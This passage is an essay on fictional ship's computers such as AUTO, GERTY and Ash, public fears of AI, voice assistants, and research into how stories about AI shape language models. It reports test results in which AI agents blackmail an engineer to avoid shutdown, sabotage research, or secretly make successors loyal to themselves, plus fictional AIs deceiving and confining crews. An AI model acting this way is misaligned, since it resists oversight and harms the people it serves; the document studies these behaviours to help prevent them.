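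AUTO demands the plant and, when the captain asks why, tells him "That is classified, Captain", according to Everyday Power's *25 WALL-E Quotes From the Lovable Robot Movie*. The captain then orders AUTO to explain. Shmoop's *Scene 19 Summary* notes that AUTO has to comply, and it plays him Forthright's message. A direct order from a captain was therefore enough to reveal the secret, but for almost seven centuries no captain had known there was one.

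In the dialogue on IMDb's *WALL·E (2008)*, the captain next asks the ship's computer when the message arrived, and it says 2110. The cast list in Criterion's *WALL·E* confirms that this computer is separate from AUTO. Sigourney Weaver, who played Ripley, voices the computer, and a speech program voices AUTO. The captain uses the date to argue that things have changed and that the plant is living proof Forthright was wrong, but AUTO replies, "Irrelevant, Captain."

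The captain finds this absurd, but AUTO is right about the order as Forthright worded it. Compare two instructions:

- Do not return to Earth while it is uninhabitable.
- Do not return to Earth.

A plant is evidence against the condition in the first instruction, but the second has no condition, so no discovery about Earth can affect it. Emory ScholarBlogs' *Human crisis* asks whether AUTO is really the villain and describes its order as having an exception in case Earth became liveable again, but the message in the film contains no such exception. If it did, AUTO would have to argue about whether one seedling is enough evidence. That would be a fair question, because soil that can support a seedling may not support a shipload of people.

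Forthright gave his reason in the message, but he didn't make the order depend on it or set a date for reviewing the order. The order's age alone should have raised doubts. If Earth had only one chance in 100 of recovering in any given year, the chance that it would still be uninhabitable after 695 years would be 0.99⁶⁹⁵, or less than one in 1,000. Even with one chance in 500 each year, it would be only about one in four. Ordering a new survey every ten years, with the result reported to the captain, would have taken almost no extra effort, especially since the probes were already flying.

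Typeset in the Future concludes that AUTO follows its programming too literally. That is partly right, since Forthright presumably wanted to keep people off a poisoned planet, and the planet is no longer poisoned. But he also told AUTO to take control of everything, which made it nearly impossible for anyone aboard to correct his mistake. He is long dead, and nobody alive has the authority to cancel the order. The captain realizes that AUTO has been running the ship when he sees it in the portraits of his predecessors.

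AUTO confines the captain to his quarters. The captain eventually gets to his feet, wrestles with the autopilot, which is shaped like a ship's wheel, and flips its switch from automatic to manual. Unlike M-5, which protected itself with a force field, AUTO was designed with an ordinary switch on its body, and Forthright's order left it in place.

### GERTY and the audience's suspicion

In *Moon*, Sam Bell works alone on the far side of the Moon, where his employer, Lunar Industries, mines helium-3 for energy. He has almost finished a three-year contract. Because the satellite link is faulty, he can exchange only recorded messages with his wife and daughter. His only companion is GERTY, a computer with a calm voice, a camera lens and a small screen that shows simple cartoon faces.

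Jones expects his audience to have seen *2001*. Typeset in the Future (2014) observes that anyone who has seen it will be suspicious of GERTY from the start, and signs around the base telling Sam to trust "ROBOTIC ASSIST", GERTY's official title, add to that suspicion. Stanton gave AUTO a red eye like HAL's to warn viewers, and the warning was accurate. Jones uses the same kind of warning to mislead viewers into suspecting GERTY instead of the company.

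At first the suspicion seems justified. Sam crashes his rover and wakes in the infirmary, where he overhears GERTY discussing "the new Sam" with headquarters over a live link that is supposed to be broken. GERTY says it has strict orders not to let him outside. Sam tricks it into opening the door, drives to the crashed rover and finds an injured man who looks exactly like him. Both are clones of the real Sam Bell, who is on Earth. The company stores its clones under the base, wakes one for each contract and kills him when the contract ends. It also jams live calls with antennas around the base.

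When the older Sam asks GERTY about his wife, it first replies that it can account only for what happens on the base. This is an evasion, because GERTY, unlike the computer in "Remember Me", knows more than it has said. When Sam presses it, GERTY tells him that he is a clone and that his memories of his family are implants. It later enters a password that lets him see the records of the earlier Sams. When he asks why it helped, it answers, "Helping you is what I do."

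GERTY apparently has instructions both to look after Sam and to deceive him. HAL kills most of its crew in a similar position, but GERTY gives up the deception. It even suggests that the younger Sam wipe its memory before he escapes, so that the company's men can't learn from it what he has done.

However, GERTY tells the truth only to a Sam who has already found his double and asks the right questions. The company had opened six of the storage trays, and the two living Sams came from the fifth and sixth. GERTY had presumably looked after the first four and watched each of them walk into the chamber where he died. The science fiction writer David Gerrold, listing memorable computers for SD Times, wrote that "Like HAL, Gerty cannot be trusted." That seems to fit GERTY's treatment of the first four Sams, but it overlooks the second half of the film.

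GERTY's help ends when it restarts. It says that it and the next Sam will then be back to their programming, and the younger Sam objects that Sams are people and aren't programmed. Before leaving, the younger Sam sends a mining machine to crash into a jamming antenna. The Sam who stays behind has a computer that serves the company again, but he can now check what the computer tells him by telephoning Earth.

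### Did the machines fail?

| | *Alien* | *WALL-E* | *Moon* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner wants | The creature, alive | The ship to stay in space | Cheap labour |
| What the people aboard believe | They are answering a signal, as their contract requires | They will go home when Earth recovers | One man is serving one contract |
| How they learn the truth | Ripley uses an override code | The captain gives a direct order | Sam finds his double and questions GERTY |
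| What the machine does then | Ash tries to kill Ripley | AUTO locks up the captain | GERTY helps Sam |

Mother, Ash and AUTO did what their owners wanted, so in that sense they worked properly. Ash had no fault to repair, and a replacement given the same order would behave the same way. The blog TechnoLlama complained in July 2026 that stories like those of HAL and Ash are unsatisfying because they put all the blame on the makers. The complaint is reasonable as criticism of fiction, but in *Alien* the Company decided that seven people were worth less than a specimen, and blaming Ash would excuse that decision.

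By the same definition, GERTY is the machine that failed, because it acted against the interests of its owner, Lunar Industries. It disclosed company secrets to a worker, unlocked restricted files for him and suggested erasing its own memory to destroy the evidence.

The other answer is to judge the machine by how well it serves the people who depend on it. Suppose a landlord secretly sets a tenant's smoke alarm to stay silent because the noise annoys the neighbours. The alarm does what he wants, but the tenant and a fire inspector would both call it broken, because an alarm is meant to wake the person in the room, whoever paid for it. Similarly, a ship's computer is meant to keep a crew alive and on course. If it will sacrifice them on an order they can't see, it is unfit for that job, however well its circuits work.

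This second standard needs a limit, because owners can have good reasons to keep instructions from a crew. A freight company might tell its computer to report a captain who tries to sell the cargo, and the order would be useless if he knew about it. The computer hasn't failed the captain by obeying. Special Order 937 is different because it puts the crew's lives at risk for a specimen, which they never accepted when they agreed to investigate signals.

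The second answer is more useful to a designer because it suggests changes to the machine as well as to the company. A computer could refuse any order that treats the crew as expendable, or show the captain every order that affects their safety. Extra computers would not help, because three copies of Mother with the same order would all give the creature priority over the crew.

Whoever controls the records may decide which account becomes official. James Cameron's 1983 treatment for the sequel to *Alien*, available online as *Alien II* (Cameron, 2020), includes an inquiry into the loss of the *Nostromo*. The shuttle's flight recorder shows that Ripley deliberately blew up an undamaged ship with no impaired systems. The Company's representative says he can find no record of a covert mission, because limited storage space requires the Company to delete low-priority data more than 50 years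 old.

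## What the public and designers took from these stories

Amazon and Google both set out to build something like the *Enterprise*'s computer, which does what the crew ask and rarely causes trouble. Mother and AUTO would be poor models for a product.

### Alexa and the *Enterprise*

In May 2016 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told a Washington Post conference that the company hoped Alexa, its voice assistant, would in the long term "become like the Star Trek computer". According to Inverse's *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos Says 'Star Trek' Inspired Alexa and Echo*, Bezos and his friends played *Star Trek* every day as children, and one of them would pretend to be the computer.

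David Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, called the *Star Trek* computer Alexa's "north star" at a Wired conference in New York in 2017, VentureBeat reported. He thought recreating it was "many decades away", and said Amazon encouraged the Alexa team to add functions based on what the fictional computer could do. Earlier that year, the company had begun letting owners wake Alexa by saying "computer".

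Google codenamed its voice assistant Majel, and the press reported the name in late 2011. According to *From Star Trek to Siri* (Faber, 2013), the name came from Majel Barrett, who voiced the *Enterprise* computer.

Limp's remark about new functions is the best evidence of influence here, because it describes how people at Amazon worked. Google's codename shows only that somebody there liked the programme. Bezos told his childhood story a year and a half after Amazon unveiled Alexa, when it was also good publicity.

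HAL's admirers have been less open. Pressman (2019), in *How Star Trek Inspired More Useful Computers*, observes that the technology industry seldom cites it. Apple may be an exception. Faber repeats a report that the company based a 1987 design for a talking assistant on HAL, presumably because of HAL's ability to converse. Amazon treats HAL as a joke. Pressman found that Alexa, when asked to open the pod bay doors, gives HAL's refusal and then adds, "I'm not Hal and we're not in space."

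### What the crew actually say to their computer

In *Tea, Earl Grey, Hot* (2021), Benett Axtell and Cosmin Munteanu of the University of Toronto studied how people on the *Enterprise* talk to the ship's computer, which Amazon wanted to copy. They presented the study at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. The paper's title is Captain Picard's usual drink order.

According to the University of Toronto's *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!*, Axtell read 69,355 lines of dialogue in transcripts of *The Next Generation* and found 1,372 exchanges between characters and the ship's computers, about one for every 50 lines. She included the computers that run the lifts, the holodeck and the replicators, which make food. She sorted the exchanges into seven kinds: commands, questions, statements, passwords, wake-up words, comments and conversation. The researchers put the data online. According to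 Stevens's *Comparing Voice User Interfaces*, it gives the episode, the speaker, the line, its type and the computer's response, so others can check the sorting.

About 95 per cent of the exchanges were brief and functional, and fewer than 70 were longer. For example, a character steps into a lift and says "Deck Five" without a please or a thank you. The computer often does the job without replying. The computer also relies on context, and the crew use screens and panels as well as speech.

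Axtell found that people use Alexa for much the same things as the *Enterprise* crew use their computer, mainly entertainment and household jobs. The ship's computer can also do heavy analysis that Alexa couldn't, such as scanning an alien life form. But the researchers were more interested in differences that don't depend on computing power. Companies were trying to make their assistants talk as much like people as possible, and Axtell doubted that customers wanted this.

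The study is good evidence of what the programme's writers imagined, but weaker evidence of what works in a kitchen. Scriptwriters have reason to keep such exchanges short, since a long conversation with a computer takes time from the actors, and their computer rarely mishears anyone. Short commands also suit people who already know what they want, but in "Remember Me" Dr Crusher doesn't know what is wrong and has to ask a long series of questions to find out.

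Munteanu thought *Star Trek* had also led people, including those who had never watched it, to expect more of voice assistants than the assistants could do. Nandini Stocker, who worked on conversation design at Google, covered the same gap between expectations and ability in a talk published by Google. According to the talk's description, science fiction makes speech technology "synonymous with artificial intelligence".

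Language models have since closed much of that gap. Amazon announced Alexa+, which uses them, in February 2025, and Google began putting its Gemini models into its home speakers later that year. People can now phrase a request loosely, ask a follow-up question and ask for a task with several steps. In 2017 Limp listed follow-up questions and short-term memory among things Amazon still had to improve, so his estimate of "many decades" looks too long, at least for conversation.

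The new assistants are in some ways less like the *Enterprise* computer than the old ones were. They encourage long conversations, which the crew hardly ever have with their computer. Amazon also advertised that Alexa+ would offer information unasked, such as a suggestion to leave early because of heavy traffic. When the older Alexa failed, it often said that it didn't understand. A language model is more likely to give a fluent wrong answer that sounds just like a correct one.

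### Assistants in orbit

Talking computers have also flown on real spacecraft, but with far less power than HAL. CIMON, a floating ball with a simple face on its screen, reached the International Space Station in 2018. Airbus built it for the German space agency, using speech software from IBM, which had advised on *2001*.

The astronaut Alexander Gerst tried CIMON that November. It could guide him through an experiment, take pictures and play music, but it controlled only its own machinery, including the small fans that moved it. The software that interpreted his speech ran on Earth. After playing him a song, CIMON kept returning to the subject of music when he wanted to move on, and then asked him to be nice. Journalists brought up HAL, but CIMON's makers preferred to mention Simon Wright, a friendly flying brain from the *Captain Future* stories.

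CIMON behaved a little like HAL, but Gerst could push it away with one hand, and the station would have kept working without it.

Alexa flew to the Moon in November 2022 on NASA's uncrewed Artemis I mission, as part of a demonstration built by Lockheed Martin, Amazon and Cisco. People on the ground used it to ask about the flight and change the cabin lighting, but it could not steer the capsule.

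Language models followed in 2025. Meta and the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton announced a version of Meta's Llama model to help astronauts on the International Space Station find answers in technical documents without a link to Earth. China's Tiangong station received an assistant called Wukong AI, which answers questions about procedures and helps with planning.

These systems advise people but don't run the air supply, so they don't pose the danger that Bowman faced. Their users can still act on wrong information from a machine they trust, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did. An astronaut who asks which valve to turn could be told the wrong one, and so needs an independent check, such as the original manual.

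### What people in Britain feared

In 2018 the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* gave expert opinion, not survey evidence, on how such stories were affecting the public. The society and a Cambridge research centre brought together more than 150 people, including AI researchers, film scholars, journalists and politicians, at four workshops over a year. They concluded that English-language stories about AI tend towards utopian or dystopian extremes and give machines human bodies too often. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the first workshop, found that films about AI keep returning to control and its loss.

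Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the Cambridge centre, then worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC on a survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. The survey, published in *Scary Robots* (2019), covered eight ideas about AI, four hopeful and four fearful, which Cave and Dihal had drawn from fiction and other imaginative writing. The researchers asked people whether they had come across each idea, how they felt about it and whether they thought it would come true. Four of the eight ideas are closest to the stories about ship's computers.

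| Idea put to respondents | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| We rely too much on machines, which replace people | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| AI gives our military smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Computers do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 48% |

People worried slightly more about relying on machines than about machines becoming powerful. Reliance also better describes the danger to *Discovery*'s crew, because HAL runs nearly everything. But the question about over-reliance included the loss of jobs and human company, so many of those who said they were concerned may have been thinking of their work.

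When 622 people were asked to describe AI to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots and only 14 people mentioned fiction. They named the film *A.I.* six times, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* twice each, and *I, Robot* and *Star Wars* once each. Nobody named HAL or *2001*. If those 622 people had been a random sample, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one person in 200 would mention HAL when asked that question. More people would have mentioned HAL if the question had been about frightening computers in films.

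About 62 per cent of respondents also felt unable to influence how AI develops. Several blamed companies or governments for never listening. That complaint is closer to *Alien*, in which the company treats the crew as expendable, than to *2001*, in which the computer kills crew members.

Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) describes a British Science Association survey in which 36 per cent of people thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. About 46 per cent opposed giving robots or AI programs a personality, an objection that would apply to the helpful GERTY as well as to HAL.

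### Surveys since language models arrived

By 2025 most people answering questions about AI could have used an AI system themselves, so they had a source of ideas besides films. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative American sample for their own metaphors for AI, and collected over 12,000 responses in 12 months. This is a better way to look for HAL's influence than a list of ready-made fears, because people can choose their own comparisons, whether to a film, a tool or a thief.

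In Britain, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* (2026) combined a survey of 2,911 adults with five focus groups and found at least six distinct ways of thinking about AI, each with its own hopes and limits. Its shorter companion, Diffusion's *UK Compass*, gives the sample as 2,774 and reports overwhelming support for more active regulation. A former teacher in Lancashire said that AI was "for those people up there", which recalls the powerlessness in the 2019 survey. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) likewise reports that British people's concerns vary with their income, their ethnicity and the use of AI in question. A single figure for how many people fear AI therefore leaves out these differences.

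*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. This suggests that the idea of a machine turning on humanity isn't what moves most people to act, though they may still believe in the danger.

### Showing people the pictures

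Researchers can't tell from a survey whether a film caused an opinion, because viewers choose their films. People may watch more science fiction because they already like technology or because they already distrust it. In one American survey of 1,035 people, those who watched more science fiction were more likely to support art made with AI and more likely to believe that it would take artists' jobs.

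*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer, Paintsil and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within a nationally representative American survey. Some people were assigned to see pictures of menacing AIs from films, while others were assigned to see virtual assistants, personal robots or no picture. The pictures made no difference to opinions about developing, funding or banning AI, but the accompanying text did. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box.

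A still picture is a weak substitute for a film, though. A photograph of HAL shows only a red light, and viewers who haven't seen the scene in which the sleeping men die won't know what it means. Anyone who does recognise the picture had formed an opinion of HAL before the experiment.

Psychologists have tried the same thing with a full-length film that had a humanoid robot in a main role. Volunteers who watched it had a clearer understanding of such robots afterward than people who watched a different film. That understanding was associated with feeling more closely connected to robots. So a film may make a strange machine more familiar as well as more frightening, though the robot in this film had a body, unlike HAL.

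Campaigners against weapons that choose their own targets call them "killer robots", and critics said that the phrase, with its echo of science fiction, was scaring the public. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this claim and found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons stayed the same when she called them "fully autonomous weapons" instead. She concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever they are called. The label did seem to affect press coverage.

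*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues), published in October 2026, reports two much larger experiments on stories, though neither concerned AI as a danger. Some participants wrote a story about their own lives with help from a language model. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about a cut in science funding that delayed a medical appointment by 14 months. In the other, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Comparison groups read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

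Writing the personal story made the danger feel closer than reading the expert's did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average writer felt closer to the danger than about 64 per cent of the readers. Policy support rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, so a story can make a danger feel real without much changing what people want done about it.

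The effect on opinions about science funding appeared mainly among people who knew little about the subject. If films work the same way, *2001* may have influenced its first audiences, few of whom had ever used a computer, more than it influences people who talk to one every day. This is a guess, because none of these experiments involved films.

### Did HAL cause the fear?

People often confuse three claims: that we cite HAL when we talk about AI, that the AI we fear resembles HAL, and that HAL caused that fear.

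Journalists, critics and engineers cite HAL, as they did when CIMON complained to Gerst. Amazon assumed that enough customers would know the pod bay doors line to make a joke about it worthwhile. The general public doesn't seem to think of HAL first, judging by the 622 descriptions. The Royal Society's workshops found that British newspapers usually use the Terminator when they discuss AI safety. A robot skeleton makes a better picture than a red light, and editors may doubt that younger readers would recognise HAL.

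The fears in the 2019 survey only partly resemble HAL's failure. Nearly half of the British respondents worried that computers might become more powerful than people, which fits HAL but applies equally to the metal brain in Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* and the computer in *Colossus*. HAL's failure involves a false alarm, a secret order and a crew with no way to check either. None of the survey's eight ideas describes these, so respondents who feared them had no matching option to choose.

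The evidence doesn't show that HAL caused the fears. Stories of machines that turn on their makers were common in pulp magazines forty years before *2001*, so people could have had these fears without the film. The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021) traces American ways of thinking about AI partly to talk of robots taking over and partly to deeper beliefs about intelligence, humanity and technology. If those beliefs came first, they may help explain why HAL frightened audiences.

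It would also be hard to find people whom such films haven't reached. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19 per cent of people said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator*. Even they may know HAL from jokes and cartoons. The paper also mentions a survey in which 58 per cent got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that figure doesn't show how much came from films.

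Researchers could still measure how watching *2001* affects people's views of AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which people answer questions about AI, read a packet of articles and then answer again. One packet, called "Doomsday", emphasises severe risks to society. Researchers could replace the articles with *2001* for one group and an unrelated film for another, then ask the questions again a month later to see whether any change lasts. This experiment would not show how the film affected people who saw it in 1968.

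### Distraction or help?

Some critics think frightening stories about AI do harm even as fiction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes what it calls the distraction argument, that focusing on hypothetical catastrophes takes attention and money away from dealing with the harm AI does now. It lists the philosopher David Thorstad among those who make the argument and cites the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who regards talk of an existential threat as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

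The Royal Society's report also warns that false fears from fiction may misdirect public debate and lead governments to regulate the wrong things or patients to miss a useful treatment. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022) adds that we should be careful about applying classic stories directly to real problems, because writers mainly want to entertain and usually aren't technologists. Clarke's account of HAL's guilt, for example, would mislead an engineer looking for a real fault.

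But frightening stories can also do some good. Participants in the Royal Society's second workshop, which looked at earlier technologies, said fear of nuclear power had partly helped because it encouraged those working on it to take safety seriously. The report also suggests that researchers use a familiar film to introduce the subject, then explain what it gets wrong. Carpenter found campaigners doing something close to this with killer robots. In her view, they were channelling a fear people already had rather than manufacturing it.

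The distraction argument depends on attention being limited, so that time spent on HAL is taken from other concerns. That is plausible for a parliamentary committee with a fixed number of meetings, but less so for the public. In the 2025 message test, people responded most to messages about jobs and children, so decades of films about murderous machines evidently hadn't crowded out everyday concerns. Interest in one danger may also lead people to read about others, but none of these surveys measured that.

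The lesson people take from HAL also depends on which part of the story they remember. The secret order and the report Bowman couldn't test offer a useful lesson about oversight, but someone who remembers only HAL's red eye may look for malice in a system that has none.

The Royal Society's report lists the robustness of digital infrastructure among the present-day problems that false fears might overshadow, and says such problems are often harder to turn into compelling stories. Douglas Adams managed it in the opening of *Mostly Harmless*, in which a ship's computer can't detect a hole in the ship.

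## What language models learned from stories about AI

Researchers can train a language model on text that never mentions HAL, which allows a cleaner comparison than they can get with human audiences. The comparison also matters in practice because companies train these models on huge amounts of internet text, including film summaries, fan transcripts and papers about dangerous AI. If the AIs in that text often resist their makers, a model may do the same when someone gives it the role of an AI. Researchers call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against what a model's makers and users want.

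A language model first learns to predict how a text continues. To continue a detective story, it has to learn what detectives usually do, and it learns what AIs usually do in the same way. Its makers then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant, and often tell it that it is an AI. This training can't cover every situation, and where it doesn't, the model may fall back on how AIs behave in the text it first learned from. It could then resist being switched off without fearing it, because resisting would be the most likely next event in the story.

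### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which AI agents harm the people they work for to achieve a goal or avoid being replaced. An AI agent is a language model with tools and a long task to carry out.

*Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil* (Felton, 2026) describes the best-known test, in which an AI agent has the goal of serving American competitiveness and controls an email account at a fictional company. The agent learns from the emails that an engineer is having an affair and plans to shut it down at 5 pm. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96 per cent of runs. HAL also acts after learning of a plan to disconnect it, which helps explain why people compared the models to HAL.

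The company, the engineer and the affair were all invented, and the emails read like the start of a thriller. The test shows that agents can behave this way but, as Silicon Canals points out, not how often they do so in normal use.

It also doesn't show where the behaviour came from. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. According to that reasoning, the model's goal was to serve American interests, and decommissioning would end its ability to do so. Hogan's novel about Spartacus contains nearly the same argument. A model could have picked up the argument from fiction or worked it out from the goal and the emails. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the text a model learns from.

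### Training models on different text

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models from scratch. The models were small by current standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They were trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The documents included news articles, research papers, film summaries and passages of science fiction.

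The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each question. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

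The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The last column shows the results after all the models had gone through the same training as assistants, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
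| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good examples added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The fall from 45 to 9 per cent is the clearest sign that text about AI affects a model's behaviour. Good examples also helped on the held-out questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. But both sets of questions offer two choices and cover similar dangers, so this is a modest test of whether the improvement extends to different questions.

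The evidence that bad examples do harm is less consistent. Adding them throughout training raised the rate of misaligned answers on matched questions from 45 to 51 per cent but made no difference on held-out ones. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so 51 per cent doesn't show a preference for misbehaving. After assistant training, this model gave fewer misaligned answers than the unfiltered one, 21 per cent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it.

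The same kind of documents did more harm when they came at the end. The model then chose the misaligned answer well over half the time, even on held-out questions, and was still worse than the unfiltered model after assistant training. The researchers can't fully explain why timing matters so much. They trained each model only once because of the cost, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

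### What the filter removed

The filter discarded any document containing "HAL 9000", "Skynet" (the enemy in the *Terminator* films) or the name of another fictional rogue AI. It also discarded documents that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "kills". In all, it flagged 9.30 per cent of the text in the main stage of training.

However, only 32 of the filter's 685 terms were names of fictional AIs. The most common triggers were technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". One discarded document reported on a public meeting about military ethics, and another came from a podcast advertising a free course on networking. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent therefore shows the effect of removing nearly everything about AI, not just stories.

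Neither this study nor Anthropic's isolates the effect of stories about ship's computers, and both mainly test for misconduct such as deception, sabotage and resisting shutdown. They can't show whether a model has learned from the *Enterprise*'s computer to wait for a question, or from other stories to take orders literally.

A more direct experiment would train one model with news and research about AI but no fiction about it, and another with the fiction but not the news and research. Tice and colleagues put the cost of a model at about $35,000, so a well-funded laboratory could afford several of each. Removing only the stories about ship's computers might have too small an effect to detect.

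### Anthropic's explanation

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic considered three explanations for the blackmail. The company's training in good behaviour might have encouraged it by accident, it might have spread from training in other skills, or the safety training might have had gaps. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so the model had little preparation for acting by itself in an email account.

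They argue that in such a gap the model treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and acts as it predicts an AI in that story would act. They found some support in a different test, in which the agent can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, though the rate was still high. The published figures are for sabotage, although Felton's account links this result to blackmail.

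The effect of the name suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude, but it doesn't show where the other characters' behaviour came from. An AI with another name might imitate HAL, but it might also draw on news reports about rogue AI or the human blackmailers in ordinary crime novels.

Anthropic then tried to change the model's expectations with new stories written by a language model. In these, an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other tests. According to Felton, a model trained on them sabotaged the cancer research about 45 per cent of the time, down from more than 65 per cent.

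A larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with positive stories, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures come from experimental models, so they aren't comparable with the 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4. Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and explained its reasons. The researchers don't know whether this psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

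These results show that stories can improve a model, but not that stories caused the original problem. Anthropic also reduced misconduct without such stories, by training the model on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these chats cut the average misconduct rate across three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Anthropic needed about 85 million tokens of practice on scenarios resembling the tests to get the same result.

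Anthropic's researchers say that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they didn't test this by removing science fiction from the training text. The company gave a broader cause, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). That text could include news stories, forum arguments and safety research.

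Some headlines were more definite, such as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Silicon Canals was more careful and noted that the work hadn't isolated science fiction as the cause.

### Tests by other researchers

In March 2026, OpenAI tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of the model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, one on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and one on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, but no safety training.

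On the original questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though they were closer together than in the first study. In more realistic chats and tasks, the differences mostly disappeared. On a version of the blackmail test, training on good examples worked better than training on bad ones, but both worked better than no examples. On a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the version trained on bad examples did best.

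OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have drawn the models' attention to misbehaviour, which made good behaviour easier to learn. If so, a story about a murderous computer might even help. But OpenAI warns that the documents may only have made the models better at recognising when they are being tested.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters. Midtraining is a stage between a model's first training on general text and its training as an assistant. In the study, the model decides which ship an invented shipping business should send on a trading run. It can choose the cheapest ship or follow a charter of seven rules.

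The researchers first trained one of their models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that put profit first, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

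Both versions endorsed the charter about equally when asked, so asking a model about its values is a poor independent check on what it will do. Bowman could likewise learn little from HAL's confidence in itself.

The charter also had two rules that appeared in the documents but never in the practice examples. The documents raised compliance with these rules from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. Rules for dispatching ships differ from ideas about how an AI behaves, and the researchers say that AI companies may use better methods. Their results still suggest that a model needs examples of a principle in action as well as descriptions of it.

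Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, likewise found that added documents struggle to override an association a model already has.

If a small number of clear examples can outweigh so many documents, stories about rogue AIs needn't make a model behave badly if it later gets good training. But good stories offer little protection if the later training rewards the wrong thing. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning specification gaming if its training encouraged it. Specification gaming means meeting the stated measure of a task while defeating its purpose.

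### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

In the study by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples reduced misaligned answers more than removing bad ones did. On the matched questions, the rate of misaligned answers was 9 per cent with good examples alone and 4 per cent when bad examples were also removed. After assistant training, the rates were 9 and 7 per cent.

That is a small benefit for discarding almost a tenth of the text, much of it harmless. Removing every mention of deceit may also leave a model unprepared to respond to it. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the wrong action and explains why it won't take it, and the filtered text contains hardly any of these.

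Tice and colleagues also tried long stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than short documents about specific dangers. They suggest that the stories had too much plot and scenery, or that a small model couldn't apply a lesson from an everyday setting to a serious one. Anthropic had better results with stories that explained a character's reasons.

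Novelists could do little about this by themselves. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of good examples to the main stage of training. At about 1.3 tokens a word, that is roughly 38,000 novels of 100,000 words each. Anthropic's first set of stories was only 14 million tokens, or about 110 novels, but Anthropic, unlike a novelist writing about a ship's computer, could choose when the model learned from them.

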